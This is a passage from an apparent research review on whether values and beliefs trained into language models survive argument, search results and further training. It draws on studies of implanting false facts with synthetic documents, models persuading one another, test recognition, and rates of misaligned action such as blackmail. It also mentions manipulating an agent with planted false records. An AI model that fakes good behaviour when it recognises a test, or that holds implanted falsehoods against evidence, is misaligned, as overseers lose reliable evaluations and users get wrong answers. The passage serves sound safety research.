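Ignoring the control can also make a value look weaker than it is. When Baines and colleagues put a few pro-charter examples into the fine-tuning of a profit-trained model, its rate of choosing the cheapest crew was 46% instead of 92%, which looks like the loss of half the value. The same change took the control from 55% to 9%. The difference was 37 points in both cases, so persistence was 100%. (This was one run, and most of their other models did lose the value.)

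That model nevertheless chose the cheapest crew less than half the time, which would not satisfy an owner who wanted profit. A report should therefore give both persistence, which measures how much of the training's effect is left, and the trained model's own rate, which shows how far anyone can rely on it.

The formula is unreliable when the original difference is small, since a change of a few points can then change the ratio greatly. It is also unreliable when scores are near 0% or 100%, because they leave little room for a difference. Replacing each rate p with 2 arcsin √p can help by stretching the scale near both ends. In the invented example, this gives a persistence of 38% instead of 42%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

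### What can make the results misleading

Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, and their controls suggest how much results can vary by chance. Four controls built from the same 27-billion-weight model had been trained on different amounts of unrelated text, which should have had little effect on how they judged fairness. After identical fine-tuning, they picked the charter's crew in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of conflicts, in order of increasing text, a standard deviation of about 8 points. If all four rates in the invented example varied that much independently, a single estimate of persistence would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Averaging four runs of each model would halve that. Asking one model more questions wouldn't reduce it, because the variation is between models.

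Researchers should vary the order of the crews because of position bias. When another model grades the replies, its instructions matter too. Jalal-Kamali had six models label replies and told them what each question was meant to test. Repeating this on a sample of 216 replies gave the same label 96.3% of the time, but only 86.6% when the judges weren't given that explanation. Length limits had also cut off some replies, because several companies count a model's hidden reasoning towards the limit. Raising the limit and judging the replies again fixed this.

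**Damage from training.** Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note by many of the dispatcher study's researchers, tested models that other teams had deliberately given a fault or an odd personality. Most had less consistent preferences than the models they were built from, and they tended to follow instructions less well. Some also brought up their training documents for no reason. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents.

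Some readers thought "fried" was too strong. A developer of one set of models replied that his team had trained them without written reasoning, which probably explained why their reasoning broke down. Another reader pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less well. These objections are fair, but they don't explain the stray mentions of training documents.

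In the dispatcher's case, damage to the model could be mistaken for a fading value. A damaged model that picked at random among five crews would choose the charter's crew only 20% of the time. But it would also choose a crew favoured by neither motive 60% of the time, and Baines and colleagues' fine-tuned models did so less than 10% of the time, so random choice can't explain their main results. However, their midtrained models had less consistent preferences than the original model, and those trained on synthetic documents followed instructions slightly less well.

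**Recognising the test.** A capable model may recognise a neat list of crews with one obvious conflict between fairness and price as a test, and give the answer the testers seem to want. Comparing it with a control doesn't solve this, because only the trained model has been trained on thousands of documents about how a good dispatcher behaves. Researchers can make the conflict an incidental part of a realistic task and check the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the written reasoning may not show this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail test and worse in unfamiliar situations, which could mean that it recognised the test or that it learned narrowly from similar training examples.

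Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models favoured in short and long answers. For each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, the models chose one of two actions, then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. Rankings of 301 values from the short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and instruction training improved the match modestly. Long answers of different lengths were also often inconsistent with each other.

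The method may explain part of this, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion weights. Still, a dispatcher that learned to reply with a single line in a ledger should also be tested on writing a full recommendation. Baines and colleagues varied the format of the training replies for one model and found no major change in the effect of midtraining.

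### A minimum test plan

A developer with a limited budget should still do the following:

1. **Train a control model.** It should differ from the trained model only in reading neutral text on the same subject.
2. **Write the test scenarios before training and keep them out of it.** They should include cases where the value and its rival agree, to check that the model can do the task, as well as conflicts at several prices. Some should fall outside every written rule, and at least one should be a longer task with tools.
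3. **Repeat the training from several random seeds.** Four runs of each model is a reasonable minimum given the variation among the dispatcher controls. The repeats should include the stage that installs the value, not just the fine-tuning that follows.
4. **Test before and after each challenge.** Each challenge should start from a fresh copy of the trained model and its control, so that the effects don't accumulate. The results should include all four rates, their spread across runs, the share of unreadable or discarded replies, and persistence.

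To measure the effect of withholding contrary data, the developer needs a model trained to hold the value and a control, each in one version with that data and one without it. Training each of these four versions four times produces 16 models, all needed before the first challenge begins.

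## Confronting the model with contrary evidence in conversation

The simplest way to challenge a trained value is to argue with the model. A conversation changes the prompt but not the weights, so its effects don't carry over to the next conversation. The most systematic experiments of this kind test factual beliefs. Others test moral and political views, but they used ordinary commercial and open models whose developers had not set out to hide one side.

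### From a direct question to a debate

Slocum and colleagues challenged Llama 3.3 70B on their 24 false facts, implanting one fact at a time. They compared synthetic documents with two other ways of implanting a fact, system prompts and model editing. For each fact, Claude wrote 20 system prompts and they used the most convincing one. Model editing overwrites the weights that link a subject to a fact. It works on short claims, so they had to break each story into single sentences.

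In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protection for abortion rights. One of the false facts was that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%.

The mildest challenge was a direct question about the fact. Both prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents usually gave the false answer. Edited models did poorly throughout, because editing often changed one detail or consequence of the story and left the rest unchanged.

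Next, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief only slightly in the document-trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. Asked about Kansas, the document-trained model replied that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had been defeated. Adding a blog post about synthetic document training to the system prompt did not weaken the document-trained models' false beliefs.

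To test self-criticism, the researchers showed models a passage containing the false fact and asked them to find the error. The document-trained model disputed a minor detail of a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the false claim and correctly stated that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. Document-trained models often found the error only when the implanted fact was wildly implausible. Telling a model that a different model had written the passage sometimes made it more critical.

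Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against the implanted fact over four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often gave in. But the arguments may not have been very good. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent objects that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law at once, but never mentions that the amendment lost.

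In a related test, the researchers confronted models with well-known facts that contradicted the implanted one. The models' replies usually accommodated both the well-known facts and the implanted one, often with vague phrases about the need for a "nuanced understanding".

### Longer reasoning

A model might find its own mistake if it thought long enough. Slocum's team tested this with six of the false facts on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They asked for up to 30 steps of reasoning, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, and told the model to think for times ranging from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of tokens by cutting its reasoning short or preventing it from stopping.

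None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the false facts. The model changed its position during reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it changed, it tended to move towards the truth on the most implausible facts and towards the falsehood on the more plausible ones. In one case, it considered 350°F and 450°F for baking a cake, wrote that 350°F was common advice, and still chose the false 450°F.

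The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. Current models can reason productively for much longer, so the result may not apply to them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training doesn't reward a model for questioning its own firm beliefs, and that future training might. Across open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones believed the implanted facts as strongly as the smaller ones, or more so.

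### Contrary documents found by search

The implanted beliefs held up much less well against documents that contradicted them. Slocum's team set up a fictional agent with a web search tool and asked it about the implanted fact. They wrote the start of its answer themselves, including a search and a result that described the truth in detail. Belief in the false fact fell substantially.

The researchers also tried the reverse, giving the original model, which had not been trained on the false fact, a search result that supported it. For most kinds of fact, the model moved towards the falsehood about as far as the trained models had moved towards the truth. This counts against the prediction that implanted beliefs are brittle, at least for facts and for this kind of challenge, because beliefs from ordinary pretraining gave way about as easily.

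The same account had less effect when it came from another source. Of these sources, the system prompt had the least effect. The account had more effect when a user supplied it, especially one who claimed more authority, and the most when it appeared on a web page returned by the search tool. Even in the system prompt, it changed the answers much more than instructions to doubt or attempts to argue did.

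A full account may work better than a debate because it gives the model an alternative, with names, dates and figures. The source also matters, since the same text had different effects depending on where it came from. However, the researchers chose when the search happened and what single result it returned. In real use, the model might never search, or its search could return several pages that disagree.

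### Do beliefs last longer when nothing contradicted them?

No group has yet given the same value to two models, withheld the contrary data from one of them, and then argued with both. The four classes of fact in Slocum's experiment offer the nearest comparison:

| Class of false fact | Example | What the original training data contained | Belief after training on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
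| Event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it | Mostly survived argument and self-criticism |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened | Mostly survived |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge that contradicts it | Mostly survived |
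| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | A large body of basic knowledge that contradicts it | Often gave way, especially to self-criticism |

The events in the top row were not the easiest to dislodge, which counts against the idea that a belief becomes brittle when nothing has ever contradicted it. But this is not a clean test of withholding, because those events were also plausible before any training. The researchers had chosen surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and used false versions in which it hadn't happened. The original model already leaned towards many of these.

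Prior plausibility, measured as the probability that the original model gave to a false answer, also accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts across all four classes on most of the team's measures. The classes also differ in how much other knowledge a false fact contradicts. A false law of gravity conflicts with astronomy, engineering and much of school physics, so a model can find the contradiction in many ways, whereas a false report about a golfer conflicts with very little else.

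The original model's high starting score also leaves little room for training to make a difference, so persistence would be hard to measure. Refusals add uncertainty because the scores cover only the questions the models answered. On direct questions about events after its data ended, the original model declined to answer about half, and the trained model declined about a fifth.

Comparing beliefs about recent events before and after the cutoff is more useful, since both kinds of event are conceivable news. Beliefs about both mostly survived, so having some reports in pretraining that contradicted the beliefs about earlier events was not enough to make those implanted beliefs fragile. A better test would train two models to believe in the same invented event, after training only one of them on reports that it never happened.

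### Beliefs that exist only in the prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag in the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag and tested whether the model treated them as its own knowledge. They also trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using the fact without mentioning its source.

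With enough training facts, this worked well on simple questions. The share of answers that followed a new false fact rose from 9% in the original model to 86% in a model trained on 10,000 facts. But under challenge, the beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on documents about the particular fact. The user first asked whether the fact was accurate, then objected that it contradicted "reliable sources and common knowledge", and finally said that authoritative references "clearly state the opposite" and told the model to correct its answer.

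Some of the lower scores come from models that never accepted the fact, rather than from models that accepted it and then backed down. The researchers scored both the same, because they counted a belief as held only if the model asserted it at the start and still did so after both objections. Dividing the final rate by the initial one would separate the two cases.

Putting a claim in the prompt was less effective for events after the training data ended, although beliefs about such events were among the most secure in Slocum's experiment. Sutradhar and Roger think that a model with no prior knowledge of an event attributes the fact to the prompt. The absence of contrary data seems to strengthen a belief that comes from training, but it doesn't make the model treat a claim in the prompt as something it knows. This gives developers who want to install a value a reason to expect less from a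 system prompt than from training.

### Moral persuasion

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much models changed their views after talking to one another. They used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In one-sided persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind, using facts, social norms, values, empathy or endorsements from respected figures.

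The researchers asked the model the same question before and after trying to persuade it. They also tested its behaviour by asking what it would do or having it choose a tool. Another model then judged which side the action supported. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's position changed. The last two columns cover persuasion by facts.

| Model | Stated view, debate | Behaviour, debate | Stated view, persuasion | Behaviour, persuasion |
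|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

These are large changes for models that were presumably trained on arguments from every side of the dilemmas, so such training evidently doesn't make a moral view stable. If a model trained on only one side changed its answer half the time, its developers couldn't attribute this to the missing arguments without also testing a model trained on them.

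The figures probably overstate the effect of persuasion. Geng and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier answer, and a model that chose randomly between two options would change its answer half the time. A better baseline would be how often models change their answers after an unrelated conversation of the same length. The researchers also chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so some of the changes concern willingness to comply rather than moral opinion. Claude often refused these requests, which may be why other models persuaded it less.

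Their second measure has a similar problem. Models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated

shift = s(y₁ − y₀)

where y₀ and y₁ are the ratings before and after, and s is 1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A positive shift means that the model moved away from its original side. After debate, the average was 29.2 points for GPT-5 and 19.1 for Claude. But ratings that vary randomly around 50 would also give a positive average, because a model that happened to start on one side would tend to come back towards the middle.

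A changed opinion may also leave unrelated work unaffected. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) compared web research by agents that had accepted a persuasive claim and agents that had not. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, the two groups behaved similarly on most measures when the claim was a matter of opinion. The study tested moral persuasion on only one task and two scenarios, which is too few to support a conclusion about values. The dispatcher's choice of crew also has much more to do with its value than web research has to do with an unrelated opinion.

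### Drift over long conversations and long texts

Geng's team varied how long they tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude, from two rounds to ten. The models' stated views changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. A test that stops after a couple of rounds could therefore catch most of the change in stated views but miss much of the change in behaviour.

Models also changed their political views when nobody was trying to persuade them. The researchers asked six models 51 survey questions before and after they read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models tended to move towards the politics of the text, which random changes wouldn't explain. Conservative texts moved them further, perhaps because most models started on the progressive side and had more room to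 move that way. Reading more of the conservative texts also produced larger shifts.

The changes in behaviour are harder to interpret. When GPT-5 did its own web research instead of reading a long text, its stated views changed in only 1.7% of cases, but its behaviour changed in 9.9%, almost the same as the 10.1% after reading. Some of these behaviour changes may be ordinary variation in GPT-5's choices when it repeats the same task.

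To find out what in the texts caused the shifts, Geng's team blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. On ten of the questions, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences blanked out. The researchers conclude that a text's general outlook matters more than its specific information. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed, because Grok 4 also changed its position in 90% of cases when it read only the 200 relevant sentences. At 20 words a sentence, 200 sentences are also just about 5% of an 80,000-word text, so the remaining text could still contain many related arguments.

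A developer therefore couldn't protect the ship dispatcher's value by screening conversations for explicit attacks on the charter, because a week of ordinary company memos about costs might also change that value.

### No search, curated search and open search

A developer who withheld contrary data in training has to decide what the model may look up afterwards. Slocum and colleagues advise anyone who deploys a model with implanted beliefs to keep it away from detailed contrary evidence, especially if it acts as an autonomous agent. The developer could turn search off, limit it to a chosen collection, or leave it open:

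| Access | Contrary material the model can encounter | Likely effect on a one-sided belief |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Arguments and documents from users | Small from argument, substantial from a full contrary account |
| Curated search | The same, plus anything the developer overlooked in the collection | Favourable documents reinforce the belief in every conversation |
| Open search | Anything on the web | Can be large if the search returns a detailed contrary account, smaller if it returns short excerpts |

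These are inferences from experiments on separate questions, since neither Slocum's nor Geng's team compared the three arrangements directly. The contrast between short excerpts and full accounts comes from Geng's team. The research agents in their experiments usually collected brief extracts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, and the models' stated views changed less than they did after long reading.

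Turning search off is the weakest protection in practice, because a user can still paste in a document. O'Brien's models, for example, were trained on data with certain biology information filtered out, but they used that information as soon as it appeared in the prompt.

Curated search can also hide whether training worked. Slocum's original model adopted false claims from a search result without any training on them. A dispatcher that always finds documents praising the charter might follow it for that reason alone. Suppose the trained dispatcher picks the fair crew 90% of the time with curated search and 60% without search, while its control does so 70% and 30% of the time. Most of the control's apparent fairness then comes from the documents and would disappear if the owner changed the collection. Developers should therefore test both models with search on, with search off, and with a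 collection that includes the case for profit.

### Telling revision from caving

When someone disagrees with a model, it may change its answer in response to the content of the challenge (revising) or to the pressure (caving). The same change of answer could be either, so an experiment has to vary content and pressure separately.

Suppose researchers give one copy of the dispatcher a sound argument against the charter and another copy an empty one. The sound argument cites records showing that small ports close as often under fair allocation as without it. The empty argument has the same length, tone and claimed authority, but cites irrelevant records about harbour fees. If choices of the fair crew fell by 30 points after the sound argument and by 25 after the empty one, only 5 points of the drop would be due to the argument's content.

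A third copy could hold an unrelated conversation before facing the same choices again. If its rate falls by 10 points, 10 of the 25 points come from talking for a while or answering twice, and the other 15 come from pressure. The researchers would also have to run all three conversations with the control model and subtract its changes.

Sutradhar and Roger objected that sources disagree, but named no source and gave no reason, so their objections were close to pure pressure. Because all the facts they implanted were false, a model would end up with the right answer whether it gave in to the pressure or revised its belief. Making the same objections to true statements would distinguish the two, because a model that merely gives in would abandon those statements too.

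Several signs suggest that caving and other irrelevant influences are common. In Geng's persuasion tests, GPT-OSS-120B changed its stated view in 22.8% to 24.4% of cases, whichever of the five techniques the other model used. The type of argument also had no detectable effect on the behaviour of GPT-5 or Claude. Much of the change seems to have had little to do with what the other model argued, though the techniques could instead have been equally persuasive. GPT-5's stated views were an exception. They changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model offered facts and 60.8% when it appealed to values, so content probably made some difference there.

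*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept each moral conflict the same but varied how the story was told and how the question was asked. Four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes in wording but highly sensitive to the story's point of view. A user who retells a dilemma from another person's perspective may therefore change the verdict without giving any new reason.

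Pressure can also stop a model from expressing values it would otherwise express. Jalal-Kamali gave six leading models 100 mildly questionable requests, with and without an instruction to leave values out of their reasoning. Llama 3.3 rejected the framing of the request in 77 cases without the instruction, but resisted in none with it. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the instruction in 25 cases, usually by objecting and then doing the task. GPT-5 resisted in 21, usually by refusing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted once and the other two models never did. How strongly a model expresses a value when nobody objects is evidently a poor guide to whether it will stand by that value under pressure. However, a model that leaves its values out of an answer when told to hasn't necessarily given them up.

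The same models gave way much less when a question had a checkable answer. Jalal-Kamali gave them 20 such questions with misleading hints, and no hint led a model to abandon a correct answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that a dispatcher could stick to its arithmetic and still give way easily on fairness.

### When a model should change its mind

Whether resistance is good depends on what the challenge shows. Bayes' rule gives a standard for beliefs:

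odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | belief true) / P(evidence | belief false)

Suppose the dispatcher is 80% confident that fair allocation keeps small ports open, or odds of 4 to 1. If it then reads reliable records that would be ten times as likely if the belief were false, the odds become 4 to 10, and its confidence should fall to about 29%. A user's bare claim that everyone knows better deserves very little weight if the user would probably make it whether or not it was true. Results from a search tool stocked only with favourable reports shouldn't make the dispatcher more confident, because the tool would return them whatever was happening to the ports.

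The dispatcher may also value fair allocation for its own sake, so its belief about the ports doesn't settle how much its choices should change. If the ports were its only reason for paying more for the fair crew, it should stop. Researchers should therefore measure its belief about the ports and its choice of crew separately. A dispatcher that dismisses good records to protect its conclusion has a fault, even if its choices remain what its developers intended.

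Slocum's team put models in situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending to believe the fact often dropped the pretence when the fact was a subtle error or concerned a past event. The models trained on synthetic documents held on to it much more. That is a success for researchers trying to implant a belief, but it is dangerous for someone relying on the answer. A value that rested on such a belief would be just as hard to correct in conversation.

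Yet a model that accepts every authoritative-looking document is easy to manipulate. A shipper who wants cheaper crews could publish false port records and wait for the dispatcher to find them. Slocum's search experiment supports this worry, because false web pages swayed the original model about as much as true ones swayed the trained models. The dispatcher should check where the records came from, look for independent confirmation, and require stronger evidence when a mistake would be hard to undo.

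Some people would prefer a model that never changes its values in conversation, because developers can't supervise every exchange. That is reasonable for a few serious prohibitions, where a clever argument for breaking one is more likely to be a trick than a discovery, but it is a poor policy for the shipping charter. A dispatcher that finds good evidence against the charter's purpose could tell its owner and keep following the charter until the owner decides. The owner would then hear about the ports, and no single user could talk the dispatcher out of its value.

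## What ordinary further training does to the value

Arguing with a model doesn't change its weights, but training does, and developers rarely stop training a model once they have instilled a value. They go on to teach it to follow instructions, write code, solve math problems and hold a conversation. None of this material contradicts the ship dispatcher's charter, but each training step adjusts weights that the dispatcher's value may depend on.

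Most experiments on this kind of training are about values, but they usually measure them through multiple-choice answers or the considerations a model mentions when giving advice. Few give the model a realistic task.

### Why a fine-tuned model might spring back

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a way of compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode, so a model that predicts its training data well also compresses it well. But the model has limited capacity, and some patterns save more bits than others. A pattern that saves one bit per document saves a million bits in a collection of a million documents, but only a thousand in a collection of a thousand. When new data changes the weights, losing such a pattern from the smaller collection therefore adds fewer bits to the total.

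Ji and colleagues conclude that the change in how well a model compresses a data set is inversely related to the size of that set. Put simply:

change on small set / change on large set ≈ size of large set / size of small set

Tice's models, for example, trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and on about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning. By this formula, further training would affect compression of the fine-tuning data roughly 140 times as much as compression of the earlier text. The formula is about predicting text, so this doesn't mean a value from fine-tuning would fade 140 times as fast.

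In experiments on models of several types and sizes, Ji's team found that performance fell quickly under further fine-tuning until the model was close to its pretraining behaviour, and then fell much more slowly. A developer should therefore test a value at several points during later training, because one early test can't show where the decline will stop. The proof assumes a particular form for the data distribution, which the researchers say needs checking against real data. They also could not afford to test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and post-training.

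If they are right, a value that a developer adds late will fade towards whatever the pretraining text favoured. A dispatcher trained on ordinary web text could therefore drift towards cutting costs, which a lot of business advice in that text recommends. If the developer had removed that advice, the dispatcher's value could fade just as much, but the dispatcher would probably end up closer to indifference than to a preference for profit.

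Further training may still erode a value that was added during pretraining. Documents about well-behaved AI made up only about 1% of the text Tice's models trained on, so according to the compression argument, what the models learned from them should be much less resistant to change than what they learned from the rest of the corpus.

### How much survived post-training

All of Tice's models had the same post-training, closely based on Olmo 3's. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then preference optimisation on about 260,000 pairs of replies. Most of the data was material such as chat, mathematics, code and puzzles. About 5% of the conversations and 10% of the pairs were safety examples, so the training slightly favoured good behaviour, though it didn't target the situations in the test.

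The misalignment rates of 9% with the added documents and 34% without them, mentioned earlier, came from a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Before post-training, when the rates were 9.2% and 44.7%, the researchers had told the models only that they were AIs. The closest match afterwards is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which gave 12.4% and 41.0%. A lower rate is better here, so the control's rate comes first:

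persistence = (41.0 − 12.4) / (44.7 − 9.2) = 28.6 / 35.5 ≈ 81%

Tice and colleagues also added the same documents to the filtered corpus, which lacked most other writing about AI. Repeating the calculation for those models shows whether the value lasted better or worse without that writing. The table covers the questions based on articles and podcasts.

| Prompt | Unfiltered, no documents | Unfiltered, with documents | Persistence | Filtered, no documents | Filtered, with documents | Persistence |
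|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7% | 9.2% | – | 30.9% | 4.2% | – |
| After: answering instructions only | 34.9% | 13.2% | 61% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 57% |
| After: "AI assistant" | 41.0% | 12.4% | 81% | 31.4% | 10.6% | 78% |
| After: "helpful AI assistant" | 40.3% | 14.1% | 74% | 32.5% | 10.8% | 81% |
| After: "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 33.5% | 9.3% | 68% | 27.7% | 7.3% | 76% |

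Persistence was about the same with and without filtering. The differences between the two columns are within the uncertainty from question wording alone, which is roughly 8 percentage points for each estimate. On the textbook questions, persistence was higher in the filtered models with all four prompts, at 67% to 101% compared with 58% to 87%. But these ratios are less reliable because the documents initially had only half as much effect on the filtered models' answers to those questions.

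These results don't support the brittleness prediction, and those from the textbook questions point slightly the other way. However, post-training was a mild challenge that included no arguments for the misaligned actions. The researchers also hadn't fully withheld contrary data from the filtered model with added documents, since many of those documents described the bad action before rejecting it.

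Among the models without added documents, the advantage of filtering fell from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the prompt. Among those with added documents, the filtered model did 2 to 3 points better with three of the prompts and 2 points worse with the fourth.

### When the order of the models changed

The strangest result came from a model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining and midtraining. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, the highest rate of Tice's four main models. After post-training, with the "AI assistant" prompt, it did so 27% of the time, less often than the filtered model (31%) and the unfiltered model (41%). Only the model trained on documents about good behaviour had a lower rate.

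This didn't happen when the researchers added the documents about misbehaviour late. In models that trained on them only in midtraining, or only in a short stage after it, post-training lowered the rates from 67% and 74% to 47% and 48%. About a quarter of the documents' effect survived. Late documents about good behaviour kept 54% and 61% of their effect. The safety examples in post-training may explain this difference, since they worked against the documents about misbehaviour and reinforced those about good behaviour.

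The effect of the documents about good behaviour lasted best when the researchers spread them throughout training. That fits elasticity, but the model trained this way was also trained on about eleven times as many of these documents. Tice's team have no clear explanation for several of these patterns, and with only one run of each model, some could be due to chance.

Effects on general personality faded more. The documents about good behaviour had lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on such traits.

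### Does harmless fine-tuning bring the old behaviour back?

In a draft they posted online for comments, Tice and colleagues reported strong evidence of elasticity. They trained the finished assistants further on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The unfiltered model and the one trained with documents about misbehaving AI apparently returned to their rates from before post-training, while the filtered model and the one trained with documents about good behaviour improved. If this had held up, it would have been a good reason to withhold contrary data, because harmless training would have brought bad tendencies back only in the models that had learned them.

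The earlier result did not hold up when the researchers repeated the test with a slightly different mixture and 728 million tokens, about six times as many as before. The models generally stayed at the rates they had reached by the end of post-training. The draft's abstract still contains the original claim, but the team has added a note saying that it had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The current paper reports no evidence of elasticity in this test.

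The model trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AI is the most informative here. Post-training had changed the unfiltered model so little, from 45% to 41% with the "AI assistant" prompt, that a reversal would have been hard to see. The model trained on the bad documents had dropped from 51% to 27%, and further training did not reverse that larger drop.

However, the multiple-choice questions were reformatted from midtraining data, so the model had already seen part of the material in this later training. The study also didn't include reinforcement learning, and Tice and colleagues say it is an open question whether the value lasts through further post-training.

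### Compassion for animals

Standard post-training data contains little about animal welfare, so compassion for animals is a convenient value for testing the effects of neutral training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on data that favoured compassion towards animals, using either about 2,500 synthetic documents or a similar number of question-and-answer pairs.

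The researchers then asked each model 26 questions about subjects such as farming and wildlife management. Another model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considered the animals' interests or suggested a less harmful option. The later training used ordinary instructions and replies unrelated to animals.

| Later examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
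|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents at first scored 36 points higher than the model trained on question-and-answer pairs, but with further training that lead shrank to 6 points and then to almost nothing. Both models had been trained on compassion, so the lead measures how much better one training method did than the other and doesn't measure how long the value lasts. The scores also partly reflect how well a model answers questions. Both models' scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples of further training, and in a separate test, ordinary instruction training raised the score of a model with no compassion training from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

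In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than this control did, and a significant difference remained after instruction training. So later training doesn't necessarily erase everything the documents taught, although this test had only 15 questions.

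Tice's documents had a more lasting effect, which the researchers suggest is due to the order of training. They added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice's team started with base models. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own experiment linking compassion to an AI's identity started from a base model, and supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of text may matter more. Their documents contained about 5 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Tice's team added throughout training. If elasticity holds, a value trained with so little text should fade quickly.

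### Helpfulness and coding

Two months later, the same research group compared kinds of further training in *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). They took a Llama model midtrained on 3,000 compassion documents and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding, all in English. They also tried reinforcement learning with 1,500 prompts of each kind. The table shows scores on an expanded version of the animal questions.

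| Later training | 30 English questions | 84 questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning on coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% | – |

The 5-point rise after fine-tuning on coding could be chance, but the 25-point drop after fine-tuning on helpfulness is much too large for that. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training changes the internal representations that compassion relies on, because both involve how the model advises people, while coding relies on different representations. They did not examine the model's activations to check this.

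A change in answer style could also explain much of the drop. When a farmer asked about a herd of wild horses damaging his land, the helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost per animal. The coding-trained model also suggested culling, but mentioned ethical concerns and listed fertility control and adoption as alternatives. Such remarks raise the test score, so a model that learned to answer briefly would score lower even if it would still choose the kinder option when asked to decide.

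The helpfulness data may also have damaged the model more generally. On questions testing that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel, the score fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training, and rose to 78% after coding. Seawell's team acknowledge that the drop is consistent with a broad loss of ability.

The experiment had no control model trained without the compassion documents, so nobody can calculate persistence exactly. The earlier study offers a rough substitute. If such a control rose from 10% to about 18% during helpfulness training, persistence would be (35.7 − 18) / (60.2 − 10), or about 35%. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different versions of the questions.

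The paper's results on general moral reasoning are harder to trust. In one run on 67 English questions, the coding-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points. In another run, which included 67 English questions from what appears to be the same set, the gap was 2.8 points and not significant. The paper doesn't explain why the two runs differ.

The group's two studies also had conflicting results for reinforcement learning. In the earlier study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised fine-tuning weakened compassion while reinforcement learning did not. In the later study, reinforcement learning weakened compassion more than supervised fine-tuning did, with fewer examples. Both studies rewarded helpfulness with a scoring model from the same family, so the scoring model probably doesn't explain the difference. In the earlier study, the system prompt explicitly described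 a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which may have kept reminding the model of compassion during training.

The later study also used different scoring models for coding and helpfulness, so its reinforcement learning results can't isolate the effect of the subject matter. Training on a third kind of data, such as mathematics, would help show whether coding protects the value or helpfulness training is unusually harmful to it. Seawell and colleagues also propose adding animal welfare to the helpfulness data, or teaching coding before helpfulness, but they tested neither.

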